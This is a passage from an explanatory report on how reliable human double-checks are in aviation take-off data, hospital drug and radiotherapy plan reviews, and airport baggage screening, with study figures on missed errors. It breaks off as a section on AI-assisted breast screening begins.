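The 18% does not directly measure how often pilots detect errors, because Berman could not tell whether a pilot had missed a deviation or had noticed it and let it pass. Many of the deviations were trivial, which helps explain why the figure is lower than the 36% of errors that crews caught in an earlier study of airline flights and the 63% in a simulator study. There was only one observer, so nobody could test how consistent the counts were. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of the opportunities to do so.

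Crews corrected 32 of 62 errors in setting up the aircraft's systems, but only one of 113 omissions of a required verification. A display may reveal a wrongly set switch, but a skipped check usually leaves nothing to see. The weight comparison omitted on flight 407 was one such check.

In 48 cases, pilots were supposed to set a group of switches from memory and then use the checklist to confirm the most important ones. Instead, they worked straight down the checklist, setting each item as they read it. This left no separate check, and pilots could miss any step that was not on the checklist.

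Dismukes and Berman offer several explanations for why well-trained crews miss things, which they describe as plausible but somewhat speculative:

- **Expectation.** A switch is almost always in the right position, so a pilot can look straight at a wrong setting and see the usual one.
- **Memory.** A pilot may answer from a memory of setting the item, and that memory may come from an earlier flight.
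- **Competing tasks.** People handle several jobs by switching between them, and can lose track of one while busy with another.
- **Lack of feedback.** When a pilot skips a check, usually nothing happens, because the item was correct anyway. Careless habits can therefore develop without the pilot noticing.
- **Reluctance to challenge.** Captains corrected 28% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers corrected only 12% of captains'. Pointing out every small lapse can also sour the atmosphere in a cockpit.

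The first two fit the "checked" and the "yes" on flight 407 well, though nobody can confirm what the pilots were thinking. Lateness seems to have mattered little, since crews on late flights made no more deviations than others. Crews flying together for the first time averaged 22 deviations instead of 14, but only eight of the flights had such crews.

The study recommends that airlines make verification slower and more deliberate, and train pilots specifically in how to challenge each other. Berman observed one first officer who pointed to each item on the overhead panel while calling it out, which drew both pilots' attention to the actual switch.

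### Separate calculations and a check in software

After the accident, Emirates made sure each aircraft had a second laptop and required the two pilots to calculate the take-off figures independently. It also added a space for green dot speed to the flight plan and trained crews to manage distractions.

Having two pilots calculate separately is a much better defence against a typing slip than having one review the other's entry, because both would have to make the same slip for their results to agree. But the results would also agree if both pilots copied the same wrong weight from a loadsheet or shared the same misconception. Before a tail strike in Shanghai in 2005, a pilot entered an A340's weight without fuel as its take-off weight. Everyone in the crew had previously flown the Boeing 767, for which that weight would have been about right.

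Software can also look for gross errors. On flight 407, the aircraft's computer held the correct weight but accepted speeds far too low for it. In July 2009, Airbus announced a function that compares the speeds the pilots enter with limits it calculates from the aircraft's weight. In a simulation using flight 407's figures, the function displayed a warning. This check runs even when pilots are distracted or assume that a colleague has already looked. But it relies on the weight in the aircraft's computer, so it could miss an error from the loadsheet. A system that weighs the aircraft on board would provide separate evidence of the weight.

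The ATSB's report contains only this one simulation of the software and no test of the second laptop, so the argument for both depends mainly on how they work. European regulators' experience suggests that advice to crews is not enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a bulletin on wrong take-off data in 2016 and expanded it in 2021, but accidents and incidents continued, according to EASA's *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025).

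### Automatic monitoring of the take-off

The last chance to detect a wrong weight is on the runway. Investigators have recommended take-off monitoring systems since 1971. When the ATSB asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about them in 2011, the FAA said it had found them more problematic than relying on good airmanship. At the time, Airbus was studying a function that would compare actual and theoretical acceleration and warn the crew if they differed too much.

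A system that monitored acceleration during take-off could have caught this error only by comparing the actual acceleration with what the aircraft needed to get off that runway safely. Flight 407's engines produced the thrust that the crew had selected, so a system that predicted acceleration from that thrust and the aircraft's true weight would have found nothing wrong.

In 2015 a European working group concluded that take-off monitoring technology was too immature for a standard. Ten years later, EASA proposed making these systems compulsory on some large aircraft. The rule would cover new designs and some existing ones still in production for airline use, and EASA expects the cost to be low or very low. The first requirement in EASA's draft guidance is a warning about errors or inconsistencies in the take-off data before the aircraft starts to roll, when they are easiest to correct.

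Public comments on the proposal were due by 3 October 2025. EASA can amend the standards for new designs itself, but the European Commission has to approve the rule for existing ones.

Engineers also need a technical standard to build to. In *Take-off Performance Awareness and Alerting System (TOPAAS)*, EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, describes a joint effort with its US counterpart, RTCA, to write one. EASA expected its rule to come out several months before the standard, according to minutes published by RTCA (2025). Other RTCA minutes (2025) record that the FAA had received recommendations on the subject after incidents and accidents.

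In October 2025 the group was still discussing what "take-off distance" should mean, according to minutes from RTCA (2026). A participant from the aircraft maker Embraer proposed separate terms for the best distance the aircraft could achieve, the distance under the regulations, and the distance the system predicts. The definition affects when the alarm sounds. With too little margin, the system may warn crews about safe take-offs, and with too much, it may warn them too late.

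According to the earlier RTCA minutes, the group also agreed that the system should act as a monitor and should not relieve crews of validating their own data. It is uncertain whether crews would keep checking as carefully. On the flights Dismukes and Berman studied, the monitoring pilot was supposed to call out when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, just before an automatic chime. Pilots missed the call about a third of the time, often speaking only after the chime, and a pilot who waits for the chime will not notice when it fails to sound.

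## Hospitals: double-checking drugs and radiation plans

Nurses who double-check a drug can make the same mistake as the crew of flight 407, with one person reading out the answer and the other agreeing. Researchers have watched nurses perform thousands of these checks, and have planted errors to see how many the nurses find. Researchers have also run similar tests on the medical physicists who review radiation treatment plans.

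### How two people check a dose

A high-alert drug is one that can do serious harm if used incorrectly, such as insulin, heparin, chemotherapy or an intravenous opioid. *Independent Double Checks*, from the US non-profit Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), describes how to check one. One person works out the dose from the order and prepares the syringe. A second person, who hasn't heard the first person's answer, reads the order, recalculates the dose and compares the result with the syringe. For an infusion, the second person may also check the pump settings and the line the drug will run through.

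When a nurse holds up a syringe, says it contains 5 units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it, the nurse has already told the colleague what to expect. Researchers call this a primed check. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices expects even an independent check to catch arithmetic errors more reliably than errors caused by a confusing label, because the label can mislead both people.

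Hospital policies often don't explain how to double-check a drug. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and colleagues, 2026) examined policies from 82 English hospital trusts. All required a second person to check at least some controlled drugs, 78% required this for drugs given to children, and 77% for drugs given into a vein. Although 63% said the check must be independent, only 26% explained how to do it or why independence mattered. When the researchers asked medication safety officers how often staff followed the policy, 4% of the 48 who responded said "always". The most common answer was "some of the time".

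### What observers saw on children's wards

*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, by the Macquarie University researcher Westbrook (2026), summarises a study that Westbrook's team published in BMJ Quality & Safety in 2021. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital and recorded 5,140 doses given to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except for timing errors.

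The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, and its policy set out the steps in detail.

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. Some doses had several errors, so the share with at least one was lower, at about 41% with a double check and 42% without. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and ward conditions, double-checking had no significant association with errors or with how serious they could have been.

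This is good evidence that the policy did not produce independent checks, but weaker evidence that primed checks are useless. Only 231 doses went without a full double check, and the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The study also counted the errors that remained, not those the second nurse corrected, so it does not give a miss probability. Some errors, such as injecting a drug too fast, happen after the check.

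For another 1,577 doses the double check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so independence can't explain the difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for a check, so many may have asked because they were unsure about something. A colleague who knows what the nurse is unsure about can check that specifically, but a nurse who feels sure of a wrong dose will not ask.

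Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. Westbrook's 2026 article cites the same study but puts the total at about 300 hours, based on more than 3,000 doses a day instead of 1,800, and does not explain the change.

### Does an independent check work?

The Sydney study included only 36 independent checks, too few to answer this question, and earlier research had not settled it either. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Of these, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking procedure. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t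 Dissuade Providers*, a reply in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, argued that both good-quality studies that measured effectiveness favoured double-checking.

In the simulation reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checks while treating a mock patient with sepsis. By ISMP's account, double-checking raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of a wrong weight-based dose only from 9% to 33%, so the second nurse helped more with reading labels than with finding calculation errors.

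The first randomised test of a properly independent check came out in March 2026. In *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026), 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair used both methods, in random order, on sets of drugs with planted errors. The simulations gave 640 opportunities to detect an error.

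| Share of planted errors detected | One nurse | Two nurses, independently |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five years' experience or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Overall, the second nurse cut the share of missed errors from about 34% to 22%. If the two nurses' failures had been unrelated, the share would have fallen to about 11%. Putting these results into THERP's equation gives a dependence of 49%, almost the same as the 50% that THERP uses for high dependence, even though the nurses checked separately.

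That calculation assumes that the first nurse checks as carefully in a pair as alone, which was not always true. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. A weaker first check therefore probably explains part of the apparent dependence. Among early-career nurses, one checker did slightly better than two, though the difference could be chance.

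Westbrook's 2026 article states that nurses were 10% less likely to find planted errors when working in pairs. This figure probably refers to how well each nurse performed, not to what the pair found between them, which would explain why it seems to contradict the trial's main result. A hospital deciding whether to keep the second nurse needs the pair's combined detection rate, which was higher overall.

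A check done properly can catch more errors, at least when experienced nurses do it in a simulation. But it took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs, and the nurses overwhelmingly said it was not feasible on a busy ward. Nobody has yet shown that independent checks reduce harm to real patients.

Other simulations suggest that rushed double-checks can be incomplete or miss errors. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs were still correctable when the nurses double-checked, but all 29 reached the mock patient. The nurses went over the incorrect step together in 14 cases without seeing the mistake, and apparently never checked that step in the other 15. Staff in *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), an exercise with planted hazards, performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. *Nurses’ Adherence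 to Double‐Checking* (2026), a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and a lack of available colleagues among the main barriers to double-checking.

### The physicist's review of a radiation plan

Radiotherapy planning starts with a CT scan, on which staff outline the tumour and the organs to avoid. They then design beams to deliver the prescribed dose. Before the first treatment, a medical physicist reviews the plan. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* describes this review as judging the plan against its clinical goals and verifying its technical details, often by hand and across several computer systems. A 2009 study it cites counted about 270 steps between a patient's first consultation and treatment, around 100 of them in planning.

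In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012) asked which checks could catch the errors that occur in practice. Two US clinics had recorded 4,407 incidents between 2007 and 2010, none of which had harmed a patient. The researchers took the 292 with the most serious potential consequences, added 30 minor ones, and judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each. The physicist's plan review could have detected 63%, and no other check reached 50%. A combination of seven checks could have detected 97% (the paper's summary lists eight). The combination included a physician's review, a pause by the radiation therapists before treatment, and measurement of the radiation leaving the patient. A widely used test of complex plans before treatment added little.

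These percentages describe what the checks could have caught if people had performed them perfectly, but later authors have sometimes treated them as actual results. *Development and validation of a checklist*, for example, gives 63% as the share of errors that physicists detect and 97% as the share stopped before they affected the patient.

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, studied 522 potentially serious near misses that one institution had recorded over three years. Of these, 356 had started before the physicists' plan review, and the review could have caught 180 of them. Of those 180, 125 reached the review, and the physicists caught 47, or 38%.

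Two years later, the same group planted 17 errors in six mock treatment charts to measure how often physicists would detect them (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, 2018). They chose types of error that incident records showed to be frequent or severe. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would real ones and detected the errors in 67% of 113 reviews.

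| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | Recorded incidents that a perfect plan review could have caught | Ford and colleagues |
| 38% | Detectable errors in the incident file that reviewers did catch | Gopan and colleagues, near misses |
| 67% | Planted errors that reviewers caught | Gopan and colleagues, mock charts |

Combinations of checks also catch fewer errors than they could. On average, four checks could have detected each serious incident in Ford's study. If each check caught only 38% of the errors it could detect, and the checks failed independently, about 15% of the errors detectable by all four would get past them all. If the checks tended to miss the same errors, more would get through.

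The physicists in the mock-chart study caught some errors much more often than others. In 92% of reviews, they caught a planned dose that differed from the prescription. They caught a misplaced isocentre, the point around which the treatment machine rotates, 93% of the time when the mistake appeared in the reference image used to position the patient, but only 38% of the time when it was in the planning system.

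No reviewer noticed that a plan had been built on the wrong CT scan. Only about six reviews seem to have included that error, so the true detection rate could be as high as 39%. But a review could easily miss a wrong scan, because the outlines, beams and doses can all agree with each other while belonging to the wrong set of images. The physicist and the resident who compared a printout with the wrong patient's chart had the same problem.

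### What planted errors can measure

When researchers plant errors, known as seeded errors, they know how many the checker had a chance to find. Incident reports don't provide that number. The 38% from the near-miss file is based only on reported errors, so it is too high if some errors got past everyone, and too low if physicists corrected mistakes during the review without reporting them.

A small test still leaves a wide margin of error. If reviewers miss four of 40 planted errors, the true miss probability could be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. Showing that a check is very reliable takes far more planted errors than most of these studies used.

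Counting detections alone can also make a poor check look good. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested five physicists on prostate cancer plans made by automated software. The software outlines the organs and designs the plan, but a user has to enter the prescription and the margin, a border around the target that allows for movement and imprecise positioning. The researchers deliberately entered wrong values in five of 20 cases. The paper reports that the physicists detected 80% of the wrong prescriptions, but its separate counts (four of five physicists in the first batch and three of five in the second) suggest a rate closer to 70%.

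Two of the physicists never commented on the margins and missed every margin error. The other three found all the errors but also flagged many correct margins, and one accepted only 13% of the correct ones. Rejecting every plan would also have produced a perfect detection rate. The researchers added "standard margin" or "non-standard margin" to the plan labels, but this didn't help. They now propose default margins and a warning when a user changes them, which would address errors before they reached a reviewer.

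A checker may also notice an error and still fail to stop it. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), one radiation therapist pointed out all the planted faults in a set of CT scans, then got distracted and approved every scan.

Planted errors are artificial in other ways. Researchers choose them from known mistakes, so the tests leave out kinds that nobody has discovered. Planted errors are also much more common than errors in ordinary work. Gopan's six charts contained 17 errors, and a physicist who finds one in a chart has good reason to look for another.

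Reviewers who know they are being tested are probably also more alert, which makes the results look better than everyday performance. Court and colleagues included patients with unusual anatomy so that there would be other problems to find, and did not say they were interested in margins. After the subject came up, a physicist who had previously ignored margins began to flag them. Airports avoid this problem by planting false threats during real work, but a hospital that planted a wrong dose in a real patient's treatment would need a sure way to remove it in time.

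Even so, planted errors are a good way to compare two methods of doing the same check, because both can be tested on the same errors. In the study that misreported Ford's figures, physicists reviewing automatically generated plans found more of the errors with a checklist. They disliked its length, and a much shorter version gave a similar improvement.

### Whether to drop, restrict or replace the drug check

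Westbrook argues for ending most mandatory double checks and letting nurses decide when they need a colleague. Westbrook's reasons are that the checks take up nursing time, had no measurable benefit on the Sydney wards, and delay treatment while a nurse looks for a second person.

Westbrook also cites a 2024 study by Leah Konwinski and colleagues, in which a US children's intensive care unit replaced double checks of high-alert drugs with single checks. According to the Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021), the project's team had turned to human factors research to understand why staff found the independent check so hard to follow and benefit from. Over 40 months and nearly 38,000 doses, reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not change significantly. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average and a single check 1.94.

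Westbrook describes this as no increase in errors, but the study counted only errors that staff reported, and removing the second nurse also removes someone who might have noticed and reported one. A modest rise in drug errors could easily go undetected in deaths and length of stay, which depend on many other things. The results are evidence against a large increase in harm, but they don't rule out a small one.

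*Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in England to find out whether a full randomised trial would be practical. The plan is to make a careful single check the default in six hospital services. Newly qualified and temporary nurses could still ask a colleague about a specific point, such as a difficult calculation. Observers will count errors before and after the change, but the study has no control group and leaves out cancer wards. It is due to finish in April 2028 (ISRCTN, 2026).

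ISMP would keep the double check but reserve it for the drugs and tasks where an error would do the most harm. In its example, the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have already calculated or confirmed a chemotherapy patient's body surface area, which determines the dose. If nobody is verifying that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle, a second person would be more useful checking that than repeating the calculation.

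This is sensible, but ISMP's estimate of the benefit is optimistic. ISMP says independent checks can detect up to 95% of errors, enough to cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. The 95% comes from pharmacy studies, and the nurses in the 2026 trial fell well short of it. Telling the checker what to look for may matter as much as having a checker. In a simulation on ISMP's own list of evidence, a second nurse using a checklist found 15% of wrong-patient errors, or 80% when the checklist specifically prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identity.

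There is little direct evidence on restricting double checks to a few drugs. *Medical error in neonatal units* (2026) reports a survey of 89 Italian units. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked the preparation of all drugs. But units with no double checks did not have significantly higher odds than those that checked all drugs, which is hard to explain if fewer checks caused the errors. The figures are self-reported and unadjusted, and some units may be better at reporting errors.

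The third option is barcode scanning. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and the software warns of any mismatch with the order. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) cites four systematic reviews suggesting that scanning may reduce errors involving the wrong patient, drug, dose or route, though results vary widely and scanning has little effect on timing errors. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* cites reductions in error rates of up to 54%. Most of the research comes from the United States, where hospitals usually supply drugs in single-dose packs. British wards rely more on stock in its original boxes and on medicines that patients bring from home, which are harder to scan reliably.

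*An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* describes a British ward where nurses scanned 243 of 294 doses. Most of the doses they could have scanned but didn't were injections of a blood thinner, which they had prepared in another room and carried to the patient without the box. Only one of the system's 14 warnings involved a real error, a tablet selected in place of an injection. Nurses may start to dismiss warnings when so few are real.

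None of these studies compares scanning directly with a second nurse, and the two don't catch all the same errors. Unlike a nurse, a scanner isn't affected by fatigue, a colleague's seniority, or hearing the expected answer first. But it only checks the packaging against the order, so it can't detect a mistake in the order or in the amount drawn into the syringe. ISMP prefers scanning for confirming the patient and the drug, and a second person for checking pump settings and mixed-up lines. Hospitals would still need a second person for controlled drugs even if the check caught no errors, because it is partly meant to prevent theft.

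## Airport baggage screening: planting false threats to test the screener

An airport X-ray machine produces an image of each bag, and a security screener decides whether the bag might contain a weapon or a bomb. If so, somebody searches it. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and its contractors screened about 2 billion bags in the 2014 fiscal year (*Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, Congress's auditor), and hardly any of them contained a bomb.

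The screener has a duty, a trigger, a criterion and the power to stop the bag, so screening is a designed check. But a screener can work for years without meeting a real bomb, so a clean record is no evidence of skill. Long periods without a real threat also make people worse at the task.

### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a rough imitation of an X-rayed bag. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

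The usual explanation is that people shift their decision threshold, meaning the amount of evidence they need before reporting a target. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests that people try to keep the number of misses about equal to the number of false alarms. When targets are rare, this requires a much higher threshold.

The table shows how large the effect could be for a hypothetical volunteer who wrongly judges 7% of pictures with a tool and 7% of pictures without one when half of the pictures contain a tool. In the standard model, the evidence from the two kinds of picture follows two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves is fixed because the volunteer's eyesight and skill are assumed not to change, and only the threshold for reporting a tool varies.

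| Tools in 1,000 pictures | Misses | False alarms | Share of tools missed, model | Share missed, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35 | 35 | 7% | 7% |
| 100 | 18 | 18 | 18% | 16% |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 39% | 30% |

The first row matches because the calculation starts from it, and the 7% false-alarm rate is an assumption. Still, a shift in threshold is enough to produce a rise of roughly the right size. The volunteer's total errors also fall from 70 to 8, so a volunteer who judged their work by how often they were right would think they were improving.

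People may also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions a third possibility, that people who keep giving the same answer get into the habit of giving it too quickly.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets greatly shifted people's decision threshold but did not significantly change their ability to tell targets from harmless objects. The average shift may be overestimated because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. The data needed for more than half of the eligible comparisons were also unavailable.

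Professionals did not differ significantly from novices in that analysis. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, had already found the effect in people trained for the job. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists during real work by slipping 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's breast screening over nine months. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than when they looked for the same ones in a set where cancer was common.

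Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Screeners seldom get such feedback on ordinary bags, so laboratory studies that provide it may overstate the effect at airports.

How often each particular item appears seems to matter too. Players of the mobile game Airport Scanner found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Players also had less practice recognising the rarest items, so a shift in their expectations may not explain the whole gap.

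### How a false threat gets into a real bag

Threat image projection is software that inserts seeded errors into the screener's normal work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe how it works:

1. The software selects a stored X-ray image of a threat, such as a gun, knife or bomb, and a passenger's bag to put it in.
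2. It places the threat at some position and angle, adjusts the colour and brightness to suit whatever it overlaps, and merges the two images.
3. The screener examines the result like any other bag and decides whether to call for a search.
4. A message then reveals that the threat was fictional.
5. The system records a hit or a miss.

A screener's hit rate is the share of planted threats they detect. TSA managers must review it monthly and send anyone below a secret target for more training. At many European airports, a screener who falls below the minimum must also pass a test in reading X-ray images before going back to work.

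Planted threats are also meant to make screeners expect threats more often. Screeners almost never see a real threat, so planting one in every hundred bags would raise the frequency to about 1%. But Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of the tools at that frequency, so planting threats at that rate would reduce the problem without removing it.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students who searched for rare letters. Planting extra targets improved detection of the others, from 68% to about 76% in one experiment that tracked eye movements. But when students were looking for both a T and an O, and every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Their eyes went first to shapes that resembled the letter planted most often.

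An airport that planted mostly handguns might therefore do little to improve a screener's chance of finding an unfamiliar bomb. But real weapons vary more than letters do, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether a mixed library could make people better at spotting weapons in general.

Telling the students about each planted target helped but was not essential. It helped most with the letter that the researchers planted less often. This fits the finding that feedback can worsen the effect of rarity, since feedback on every bag would mostly remind screeners that bags are harmless, while feedback on planted threats reminds them that threats turn up.

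Other evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies, including having two people search together and making people answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms, which at an airport would mean more searches and longer queues. In the breast-screening study, planting known cases was no more effective than having two people read each scan. According to Becker and colleagues, earlier research found that detection rose at airports that adopted projection compared with those that had not.

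### What the hit rate measures

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88% of projected threats, a miss probability of 12%. Earlier studies reported hit rates of about 80% to 90%. Few of the designed checks in other industries have a figure based on so many trials, but the 88% rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect a real threat.

Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the airport's projected images for realism. They judged 34% unrealistic because the threat seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no attacker would have put it (for example, a gun on top of a small purse). They found such flaws in 65% of the images with threats among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with threats in a bag.

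Unrealistic images should generally be easier to detect. If screeners caught all of them, an overall detection rate of 88% means they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. They would then have missed about 18% of realistic images, one and a half times the 12% implied by the official score. The miss rate for real threats could be higher still if attackers hide things better than the people who build the image library.

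Like the detection rate in the tests of radiation plan reviews, the hit rate excludes false alarms. To tell whether a rising hit rate reflects better skill or a lower threshold for flagging bags, managers also need to know how many harmless bags the screener sends for a search.

Monthly scores are also noisy. Suppose each screener sees 50 planted threats a month and must retrain after detecting fewer than 40. A screener with a true hit rate of 88% would fall short by chance in about 3% of months, and would have roughly a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once a year. A screener with a true hit rate of 75% would still pass about one month in four. Combining several months would better distinguish strong screeners from weak ones, but a weak screener would stay on the job longer before anyone noticed. Comparisons between screeners are more reliable than the absolute figure, because those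 who do well on projected threats also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

In the United States, TSA headquarters did not always receive the results. GAO found that almost 14% of airports sent it no projection data in the 2013 fiscal year. At some airports the software was incompatible with new X-ray machines, and staff had turned projection off for long periods. Some older machines could not upload their results, and nobody had sent them in by hand. TSA had also not analysed national trends in the scores it did receive. It agreed to collect complete data and to analyse the trends.

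Even complete data would be hard to compare from year to year. TSA may replace an image that nearly everyone detects with a harder one, so a falling hit rate could reflect worse screening or harder images.

### Sending people through with real objects

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a weapon or a simulated bomb through the checkpoint, or packs it in checked baggage. TSA's main programme ran about 6,500 of these tests a year when GAO examined it. That averages about 15 per airport, far too few to score individual screeners. A separate "red team" designs attacks around current intelligence, and the department's inspector general also runs tests.

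| | Threat image projection | Covert test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A stored image | A physical object |
| What it tests | One person's reading of an X-ray image | Equipment, screeners, searches and procedures together |
| Main reason a score may be too high | Some images look artificial | Staff recognise the tester |
| Main reason a score may be too low | Some library images may be unrealistically difficult | The tester knows the system's weaknesses |

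Recognition of the testers was a serious problem. In 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat its local tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran the tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had difficulty finding role players whom screeners wouldn't recognize, and one small airport used new recruits, members of the National Guard and FBI employees. The gap between the contractor's results and the local results narrowed after headquarters shared the contractor's findings with local managers.

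Red-team tests have the opposite bias. Good Morning America reported that John Pistole, then head of TSA, called the team's members "super terrorists" in 2013 and said they could hide things in ways the best terrorists could not. A high failure rate against such testers shows that a well-informed attacker could succeed, but not how often an ordinary one would.

Most covert test results are secret. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, a figure that goes back to news reports of the inspector general's tests in 2015. The figure covers the whole checkpoint, so comparing it with a laboratory miss rate is misleading. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the tests took place at eight airports and that investigators blamed technology and procedures as well as human error. The inspector general, John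 Roth, said "layers of security" were "simply missing".

Both measures could be accurate and still differ widely. If a screener flags 88% of dangerous bags, and the colleague who searches them finds the object 70% of the time, the checkpoint stops only 62%. The baggage screener also never sees objects hidden under people's clothes.

A further round of checkpoint tests found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, according to the inspector general's unclassified summary (DHS OIG, 2017). More recently, even the people responsible for fixing the problems have had trouble seeing the results. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that DHS classified a key red-team finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people. A memorandum of 18 September 2025 imposed the restriction, and the inspector general asked DHS to lift it so that his office could discuss the finding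 with TSA (AlterNet's *Ex-Trump chief caused 'serious vulnerabilities' to security with TSA report lies*). When CBS News published its report, auditors were still waiting for a formal decision on their recommendations.

### When software looks for the bomb

For checked baggage, an explosive detection machine usually scans each bag first, and its software raises an alarm if something inside meets its criteria for a possible explosive. An operator then examines the image and follows a flow chart to decide whether the bag needs a search. Bags that cause no alarm normally continue to the aircraft without anyone examining the image, so the operator has no chance to catch an explosive that the machine missed.

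This arrangement doesn't solve the problem of rarity, because real bombs are still rare among the flagged bags. The National Academies attribute these machines' many false alarms to TSA's emphasis on missing as few threats as possible. If a machine flags one bag in five, real bombs can be at most five times as common among flagged bags as among all bags. If one bag in 10 million held a bomb, at least 1,999,999 of every 2 million alarms would be false.

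Newer scanners for cabin bags produce three-dimensional images that the screener can rotate. Where these scanners also detect explosives automatically, the screener must judge the area the software has marked and search the rest of the bag for knives, guns and other threats. Planted threats would need to appear in both marked and unmarked areas. If they always came with an alarm, the tests could not reveal automation bias, the tendency to overlook what a machine has not flagged.

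Published tests give little information about how well people and software screen bags together. In September 2014, the inspector general's covert tests of checked baggage found failures by both. TSA had no process for determining why equipment had failed a test, and could not independently check whether machines in use still met their detection standard. Its screening of checked bags had not improved since 2009, despite more than $550 million of investment (DHS OIG, 2015). DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA’s Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again reported problems with screeners, procedures and equipment. The unclassified summary does not give the number of threats the machines missed or the number the operators wrongly cleared.

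GAO found that TSA had rated its body scanners, another automatic system, without counting how well staff resolved the alarms. By June 2015, TSA was including both scanner and staff performance in its tests of the next generation. Staff errors can make a large difference. If a scanner raises an alarm for 90% of threats and operators wrongly dismiss one in five of those alarms, together they stop only 72% of threats.

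## Reading medical scans with AI: how a good machine changes the human checker

Medicine has better evidence than airport security on how well people and software check images together. In breast screening and colonoscopy, researchers have measured what doctors find with the software, without it, and when it is wrong. The software can help doctors find more cancers, but it also changes how they search images and may leave them worse at finding disease on their own.

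### Where the machine fits in

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the burden of this built-in check in Germany, where radiologists are scarce and each reads hundreds of images a week, most showing no cancer. Programmes can add software to the process in several ways, and some combine them.

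| Arrangement | What the doctor knows before judging | If the machine misses a cancer |
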